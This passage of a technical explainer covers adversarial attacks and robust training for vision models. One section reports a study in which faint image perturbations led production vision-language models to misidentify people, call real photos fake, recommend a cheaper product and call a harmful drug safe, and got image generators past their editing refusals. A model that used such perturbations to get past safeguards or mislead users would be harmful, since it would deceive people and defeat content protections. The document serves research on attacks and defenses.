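3. Average the changes, counting those that keep the wanted label as positive and the rest as negative. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 1.

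Chen and colleagues proved that the expected direction in step 3 approaches the true gradient direction as the random changes shrink. An attacker can also combine queries with transfer. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses transferred images as better starting points for a query attack.

The less the attacker can see, the more queries a chosen label takes:

| Attack on ImageNet networks | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
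|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from four networks, Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Chosen label | 11–46% | 0 |
| Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 99.7–100% | 31–197 (average) |
| Estimated gradient, Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Estimated gradient, Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
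| Estimated gradient, Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The query attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Square Attack needed few queries partly because its goal was easier. Ilyas and colleagues quote one image service's price of $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the attack with all scores would cost about $28 per image and the attack with labels alone about $6,500. Services can also limit the rate of queries or block users who send many similar images, but these measures don't hinder pure transfer attacks.

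### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker who paints a sign or prints a sticker has a different difficulty. The camera will photograph the object from unknown angles and distances and in changing light, and a change computed for one exact picture may stop working when the pixels shift. Expectation over transformations deals with this by optimising the average loss over many simulated views:

minimise the average over T of loss(θ, T(x + δ), t)

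Here T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale or brightness. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each and updates the pattern using the average. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from the front but 5 from the left and right, so the target label has a probability of 90% from the front and under 1% from the sides. Another has a loss of 0.6 from all three angles, which gives a probability of 55% each time. The attacker would choose the second pattern because its average loss is 0.6, compared with about 3.4 for the first. The attacker still needs gradients, which can come from a substitute model.

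*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) similarly targets cars that judge distance with a pair of cameras. It describes a camouflage texture that covers an object and blends it into the background, and reports that the texture worked under varying viewpoints, lighting and weather.

Some physical attacks are much simpler. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates its distance from the shift between them. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, a point that matches at a shift of d matches about equally well at d + s and d + 2s, and the system may choose the wrong shift. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi tested this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous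 vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary fences can also cause the error without an attacker.

The announcement gives no success rates, and repetition alone does not always fool the system. In one test in *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres.

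### Production vision-language models

Striking recent evidence for transfer comes from vision-language models, which take an image with a written question and reply in text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercially deployed models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They also tested image generators from three of the same companies. They deliberately used old techniques and had no access to the weights.

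The changes were computed on several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and its description get similar embeddings. The attacker picks a target picture or phrase and uses PGD to bring the altered image's embedding close to the target's on all the public models at once. The usual budget was 8/255. Randomly altering the image during the search helps the result transfer to other models. A production model that represents images in a similar way then answers as if it had received the target.

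| What the attack made the model do | Images | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| Name a chosen wrong person | 90 | 4 | 22.2–54.4% |
| Fail to name the right person | 90 | 4 | 84.4–95.6% |
| Accept an explicit image for editing | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |
| Accept an edit that it refuses for pictures of women | 100 | 1 | 81% |
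| Accept an edit that it refuses for public figures | 100 | 1 | 86% |

In the three editing tasks, the models refused every unaltered image. The naming tasks leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to identify people. In smaller demonstrations, all the models recommended a $50 watch over a $440 one after the attackers moved the cheap watch's embedding towards that of a Rolex. Five of the six models said a drug that causes birth defects was safe in pregnancy, though this took a perturbation budget of 32/255.

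The drug needed a larger budget because its box carried printed text, which the models read well. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model, and the attack worked only when the change also covered the text. Success also depended heavily on ε, and at 4/255 the attack almost never made a model name the chosen person. The changes are often visible at high resolution, and a long answer can reveal the attack by mentioning the target.

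Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target images by hand, so the percentages are not averages over arbitrary pictures. They call the percentages lower bounds because a real attacker could test many variants in private and publish the one that works. That reasoning holds for a determined attacker who can choose any images, but it applies less well to someone who has to alter one particular picture.

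In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette. This fits the idea that changes transfer between models when they contain features that many models recognise. Images designed to make a model break its own rules transfer much less reliably, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

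### Do real attackers need any of this?

Critics have long objected that attackers have simpler methods. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker over it, and Rampazzi's stripes need no optimisation either. Florian Tramèr, one of Zhang's co-authors, gave a talk in 2021 called "Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?".

Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler methods often achieve the same ends, but argue that vision-language models have created a setting where the change has to be hard to see. A user who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine assumes that the chatbot is judging the picture on the screen. An obvious forgery would warn the user, but a faint change gives them no reason to trust the false answer any less than the chatbot's other answers.

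This argument is convincing for false answers about news, people and products, because a rumour or fraud can succeed even if some users notice the noise. It is weaker for content filters. An attacker trying to evade a filter wants people to recognise the forbidden content and has little need to hide the alteration, so a cruder method might work just as well.

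## How is robust training posed as an optimisation problem, and what does it cost in accuracy?

A defender can also use PGD to search for the change to an input that raises a network's loss the most, then train the network to have a low loss even after that change. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a single optimisation problem, and the networks at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard are all trained by trying to solve some version of it.

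### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Robust training adds the attacker:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an image, y its correct label and Δ the set of allowed changes. The part in square brackets, called the inner maximisation, is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice the average covers only the training set, although ideally it would cover every image the network might meet.

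Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the defender fixes the weights first. A white-box attacker, who knows those weights, then picks the worst δ for each image separately.

A low inner maximum guarantees that the network is robust on that image. For example, if the worst-case loss is 0.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of at least e^(−0.5), or 61%, under every change in Δ, so no attack within the budget can succeed. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD may return a lower value.

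Problems of this form are much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation work on the same kind of problem, looking for the decision that does best when uncertain data take their worst values within a stated set.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, applied this to a popular kind of linear classifier. Their attacker has one budget to share among all the training examples. They proved that, if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the min-max problem is identical to minimising the training loss plus a constant times a norm of the weights. Statisticians already used this penalty, called regularisation, to stop classifiers from fitting the noise in their training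 data. The proof shows that it is also a defence against this attacker, and Xu and colleagues mention spammers who alter their messages as one reason to want such a defence.

### The exact solution for a linear model

In a linear model with two classes, the attacker's half of the problem has a formula. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the model's score be w·x + b, meaning each input value times its weight, all added up, plus a constant b. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. As in the cat-and-dog example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can lower it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

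worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The usual loss for such a model is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises as the margin falls, so the smallest margin gives the largest loss. Robust training then becomes

minimise over w and b: the average of log(1 + e^(−(worst-case margin)))

The problem no longer includes a maximisation over the attacker's changes. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, give the general version, in which each norm used to limit the attacker's change produces its own penalty on the weights. An ℓ2 budget, for example, penalises the Euclidean length of w instead of the sum of absolute weights. They also show that the resulting problem is convex, so a solver can reach the global optimum.

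For the cat-and-dog classifier the penalty is about 4.8, so an attacker can change the predicted label of any image whose ordinary margin is smaller than that. Moving weight from some input values to others helps, but scaling up all the weights doesn't, because the margin and the penalty grow by the same factor. Roughly, a weight on value i is worth having only if it adds more than ε|wᵢ| to the typical margin. Robust training against ℓ∞ changes therefore tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to Lasso, a standard method for selecting a few relevant variables.

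Even the convex problem can be slow to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression version to predict the traits of 504 lines of wheat from their genomes. A general-purpose solver had not finished after a day, while one they designed for the problem took less than five minutes.

### Adversarial training

Neither half of the problem has a formula for a deep network. Adversarial training, the usual method, alternates between them:

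1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Hold these changes fixed and compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images, with respect to the weights. The labels are still the correct ones.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
5. Go back to step 1 with the next batch, and continue until training ends.

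Step 2 distinguishes this method from adding a stock of adversarial examples to the training set once. The weights change after every batch, so old adversarial examples become outdated and the attacker has to search again. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fits a wide range of later methods into one template of this kind. The methods differ in the starting point of the search, the attack, the labels, the loss, or the extra data.

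For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra forward and backward passes, which makes training several times slower. They thought restarting PGD within a batch was unnecessary because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

Using an attack that takes less computation in step 2 can make the defence fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method, it classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that same attack but 0.0% under PGD.

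### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 of the algorithm takes a liberty. The defender wants to lower the worst-case loss,

φ(θ) = max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

and when the weights move, the worst δ moves with them. Step 3 ignores this and treats δ as a constant. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, a set of lecture slides, states the difficulty as having to differentiate with respect to a maximisation, and answers it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. The theorem has two conditions:

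- Δ is compact, which for these purposes means closed and bounded. The usual norm budgets are.
- For every fixed δ, the loss is differentiable in θ, and its gradient varies continuously as θ and δ vary.

Under these conditions φ has a well-defined slope in every direction. If only one change δ\* attains the maximum, φ also has a gradient, equal to that of loss(θ, x + δ\*, y) with δ\* held fixed. Step 3 computes this gradient.

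A small example shows why the attacker's adjustment can be left out of the gradient. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with one weight θ and a change δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6 the worst change is δ = 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.18. If θ rises to 0.61, the attacker adjusts to δ = 0.61 and the loss becomes 0.18605. Had δ stayed at 0.6, the loss would have been 0.18600. The change in θ alone therefore accounts for 0.00600 of the total rise of 0.00605. The share due to the attacker's adjustment approaches zero as the step in θ gets smaller, because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

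If several changes tie for the worst, the slope of φ in any direction is the largest slope that any of them gives. A step that lowers the loss for one of them may raise it for another.

If a network met the theorem's conditions, attacking each input, holding the change fixed and training on the result would follow the true gradient of the worst-case loss wherever the worst change is unique. This seems to be the justification adversarial training needs, but real networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues knew this, and relied on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

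### The first results

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 99.2% on clean digits but fell to 6.4% under an attack using a single gradient step.

Part of this success is specific to MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that its first layer had learned to use only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which just compared a pixel with a threshold. The digits are almost pure black and white, so a threshold removes most changes to the dark pixels. When the researchers built similar thresholds into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

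Photographs have no such shortcut. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, when attacked with twenty steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

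Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the narrow network and 7.9 for the wide one. Mądry and colleagues suggest that a boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and so needs a larger network. On MNIST, their smallest networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but under adversarial training they assigned every image to the same class.

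The 45.8% figure has held up fairly well. RobustBench now lists the model's accuracy as 44.04% under AutoAttack and 87.14% on clean images. Later networks are far more robust. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but thought secure networks were within reach.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

The min-max problem has no setting for how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They start by splitting the errors that a network makes under attack into two kinds:

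robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Mądry's wide network has a natural error of 12.7% and a total error of 54.2% under PGD, so its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

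Reducing natural error can increase robust error, as a toy problem shows. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can flip every prediction and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker cannot change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

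The training method that came out of this analysis, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. Write f(x) for the network's output on x and β for the weight on robustness (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ):

minimise over θ: the average of [ loss(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one. It pushes the decision boundary away from the images, whichever side they are on. It doesn't use the correct labels, so a defender can also apply it to unlabelled images.

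The training loop is nearly the same as before, except that PGD now searches for the change to x that moves the output furthest. The search has to start slightly away from x. At x, the two outputs are equal, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a CIFAR-10 network and measured robust accuracy with twenty steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255.

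| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy means losing steadily more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

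In a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. AutoAttack has since reduced the robust figure to 53.08%, according to RobustBench, which is still nine points above Mądry's model. With β = 1, TRADES did better than Mądry's model on both measures, with 88.64% clean accuracy against 87.30%, and 49.14% robust accuracy against 47.04% under a similar attack. Mądry's model therefore lost some accuracy because of its training method, not because robustness required it.

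### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

How much of the loss is unavoidable is a disputed question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which some loss is certain. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
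- Many weak features, d of them. Each is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on a small number η if the label is +1 and on −η if it is −1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the right label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for the highest clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

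An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. When the label is +1, the average of the weak features is then centred on −0.03, and its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
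| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The formula for linear models leads to the same conclusion. A weight v on a weak feature adds 0.03v to the average margin, but the attacker can subtract 0.06v. Robust training therefore drops the weak features and loses the extra clean accuracy they provide.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their example, any classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, or 76% when it is 96%.

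The bound arises because the classifier can't distinguish some clean inputs from attacked ones. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. An attacker can make the other 95% look just the same, even though the strong feature is right and the weak ones are now wrong. A classifier that relies on the weak features gets the clean 5% right and the attacked 95% wrong, and one that relies on the strong feature does the reverse. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the two kinds of input would still look the same.

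Tsipras and colleagues think that image classifiers may be in a similar position, with many faint patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, as extra training data would. As the training set grew, the benefit faded, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that large training sets let ordinary networks learn faint patterns that robust networks have to ignore.

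### Replies to the trade-off argument

One reply is that the attacker in this example changes the correct class as well as the input. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) considers a version with one weak feature and argues that, on a stricter definition, the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, though it grants that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. In the example above, an unaltered input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03 is about 3.5 million times more likely to have the label −1 than +1. A classifier that answers −1 for such an input is giving the best possible answer, and in that sense the attacker has changed the class. Researchers chose the standard image budgets so that altered images would keep their class.

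Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real datasets are far enough apart by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, or 54 of the 255 steps in pixel value. Moving both images 8 steps towards each other would close only 16 of those 54 steps. The gap was also more than 2ε in the three other datasets they tested, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

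They then proved that separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier picks the class with the point nearest to its input. If an image of a dog is moved by at most r, it is still within r of the dogs and at least r from every other class. The classifier therefore still answers "dog", except for a possible tie when the image moves by exactly r. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100%.

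In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the two classes aren't separated in this way, because they follow bell curves whose tails overlap. Their bound also requires an ε of at least 2η, the distance between the centres of the two classes, whereas the budgets used for images are much smaller than the measured separation between image classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

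The proof is sound, but the measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. A large difference in one pixel is enough to make the ℓ∞ distance large, and two photographs will nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, even when both show dogs. Even if 50,000 samples are far apart, the classes may not be, because there could be ambiguous images in between that the dataset doesn't contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the datasets and not the distributions behind them. They seem right to argue that ambiguous images must at least be rare, since they hardly turn up in the test sets, and that high accuracy should be possible on those test sets.

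A better reason to believe that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people seem to be both. They supply the correct labels, and small changes to the pixels don't change their answers. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people can't see. If so, the last few points of clean accuracy may be incompatible with robustness, but this would hardly explain a loss of eight points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes people can easily tell apart.

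Even when a robust classifier exists, it may not be possible to learn it from the available data. The classifier in Yang's proof depends on the distance to every possible dog, including those outside the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalises this problem in a theorem called "No Free Robustness". The theorem describes a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists, and a simple algorithm always learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The paper uses it to show that these two conditions do not guarantee that the robust classifier can be learned from the same data, and argues that robust classification needs more data.

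Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 93% of its training images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The network had come close to solving the min-max problem on the training images, but it was much less robust on new ones. The gap was smaller on clean images, where accuracy was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing. A network of the same kind trained without adversarial examples reached 93.8% on the clean test images.

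They tried to close the gap with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy about the same, at 84.7%. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. The gains were modest, and the best robust network was still seven points behind the ordinary one on clean images. So a network can in theory have both kinds of accuracy at the usual budgets, but the theory doesn't show how to train one.

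### The measured cost

Papers on robust training usually report the robust network's clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary network of the same design. In the VanillaBench comparison of July 2026, Bunzel looked up the ordinary network's accuracy for almost all of the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is, on average, than that of their ordinary counterparts. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

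| Benchmark | Robust models | Gap to ordinary model of matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched column comes closest to showing the accuracy lost to robust training itself, since the last column also includes the difference between older and newer architectures. However, about half of the matches are approximate, because for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture and used a related one. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where only 10 of the 38 matches are exact and the gap shrinks by 3.5 points without the others. All 30 ImageNet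 matches are exact.

The ordinary accuracies are also not entirely comparable, because they come from papers and code collections with different training recipes. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture, while the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would cut the gap by more than a percentage point for every robust model of this architecture. However, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row trained on additional images, which should have raised their clean accuracy, so robust training with equal data probably reduces accuracy by more than the table shows.

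The drop in accuracy varies widely around these averages. Among the exact matches for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, it ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points. One ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than the ordinary version of its architecture, but that difference is too small to mean much, since some of the ordinary ImageNet figures come from an older training recipe than the best one available. Because the drop varies so much between methods, it can't be a fixed property of the images.

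Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists two such systems for CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 95.19% and 95.23% and robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. Their clean accuracy is about the same as that of the undefended WideResNet-28-10, but more than four points below that of the best ordinary network. A single robust network, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Combining networks therefore raises clean accuracy by about two points but lowers robust accuracy by between one and three points, and the defender has to run two networks.

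## Why is the robust training problem hard to solve?

For deep networks, Danskin's theorem does not guarantee that every weight update in adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the loss is not smooth in the weights. The loss is not smooth because most networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero.

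Even with a smooth loss and an exact maximum, a gradient step might not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues inferred, as a corollary of the theorem, that moving the weights against the gradient at any one worst change lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Cevher marks this corollary as "proven wrong". It fails when several changes tie for the worst.

### When several changes tie

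Suppose a model has two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and an attacker can make only two changes. The first change gives a loss of θ·a, where a = (1, 2), and the second gives a loss of θ·b, where b = (1, −2). The worst-case loss is the larger of the two. At θ = (0, 0) the two losses tie at zero. The gradient of the loss under the first change is a, so a trainer who has found only that change takes a step of −ηa, where η is the learning rate.

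| Update from (0, 0) | New weights | θ·a | θ·b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ηa | (−η, −2η) | −5η | 3η | 3η |
| η × (−1, 0) | (−η, 0) | −η | −η | −η |
| −ηa, then −ηb | (−2η, 0) | −2η | −2η | −2η |

The step −ηa makes the model much better against the change it was trained on but worse against the other, so the worst-case loss rises to 3η. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this rise, since 3η is positive for every η above zero. A step along (−1, 0), however, would lower both losses.

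In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. They showed that a step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Danskin's theorem is correct, but the slope it gives depends on all the perturbations that tie for the highest loss, so a trainer who knows only one of them can't tell whether a direction reduces the robust loss.

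Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. Suppose θ·b starts 0.01 below θ·a. The worst change is unique and its gradient is correct, but any step with η above about 0.0033 still raises the worst case. If θ·b starts slightly above θ·a and PGD returns the first change by mistake, every step raises the worst case.

Near-ties seem to be common. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly different changes with similar losses, much as Mądry's group found with 100,000 restarts. But this doesn't show that training goes wrong. The step in the example backfires because a and b point in conflicting directions, and two very different changes to an image could still lead to similar changes to the weights.

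Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that computes many strong changes for each image and looks for an update that lowers the loss for all of them. In the example, it would choose (−1, 0). For a real network, the method can only approximate the right direction because the set of worst changes may be infinite, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out.

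On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with this method than with PGD training, but only in networks that used smooth functions instead of ReLU and had no batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Most image networks use both ReLU and batch normalisation, and in those Latorre and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training still did better. They had no theory to explain this. Cevher concludes in the lecture that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

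The last row of the table suggests a reason. After the bad first step, the second change is the worse one, so the attacker finds it and the trainer steps against b. Together, the two steps lower the worst case by 2η, as much as two steps along (−1, 0) would. Over many updates, the trainer steps against the conflicting changes in turn, and the harmful parts of those steps cancel. The cancellation is exact here because the losses are linear in the weights, but it may be only approximate in a deep network.

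Updates are noisier in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* measured larger gradients that also varied more from batch to batch, which slows the usual optimiser. To counter this, the paper limits how much each image contributes to the average gradient.

### Raising the loss is not the same as causing an error

So far the attacker has tried to maximise the same loss that the trainer minimises. This is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue against this formulation because the attacker's goal is to cause errors, and raising the cross-entropy does not always cause one.

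The trainer can safely use cross-entropy, because a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above 50%, which rules out an error. But a loss above 0.69 doesn't guarantee one, as these two changes to an image with ten possible labels show:

- The first change leaves the correct class with a probability of 11%, one rival with 9% and the other eight with 10% each. The loss is 2.21, and the answer is still correct.
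- The second change leaves the correct class with 49% and one rival with 51%. The loss is only 0.71, but the answer is wrong.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an error by choosing a change that gives a higher loss but leaves the answer correct. This can happen even if the search finds the highest possible loss, so more PGD steps or restarts won't fix it. It can't happen with only two classes, because the loss then exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) exactly when the answer is wrong.

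Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. Write z for the logits, y for the correct class and j for a wrong one:

- Attacker: for each wrong class j, find the allowed change δⱼ that maximises zⱼ(x + δⱼ) − z_y(x + δⱼ). Keep the change for which this margin is largest, and call it δ\*.
- Trainer: choose θ to minimise the average of loss(θ, x + δ\*, y).

If the largest margin is positive, δ\* causes an error. If it isn't, no allowed change makes any wrong class score higher than the correct one. So an attacker who solves this problem exactly always finds an error when there is one. In practice the attacker still uses a local search for each class, which can fail as before.

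The attack, which Robey and colleagues call BETA ("best targeted attack"), is close to the one that Gowal and colleagues had used for testing and proved optimal for linear networks. Robey and colleagues' newer argument covers any network but assumes a perfect search. They also train on the images the attack produces. BETA takes a lot of computation, since it needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, where PGD needs one, and would need 999 on ImageNet.

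The comparison of training methods used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. The best checkpoint is the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training, and the last checkpoint is the version at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
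|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With PGD, robustness on test images peaks partway through training and then falls by about four points, an effect called robust overfitting. With BETA, it hardly falls. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. Their results are consistent with that, but BETA also differs from PGD in that it trains on the strongest of nine attacks, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

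The gain is much smaller for a defender who keeps the best checkpoint. Ten-step BETA then beats PGD by 0.7 points under attack and 1.7 points on clean images, but its attack takes about nine times as much computation. Correcting the mismatch has not made networks much more robust.

The better objective was already in use for testing. A 30-step BETA attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which runs much longer, on nine of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. But a targeted attack from AutoAttack, also limited to 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine.

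### Why min-max problems are harder than minimisation

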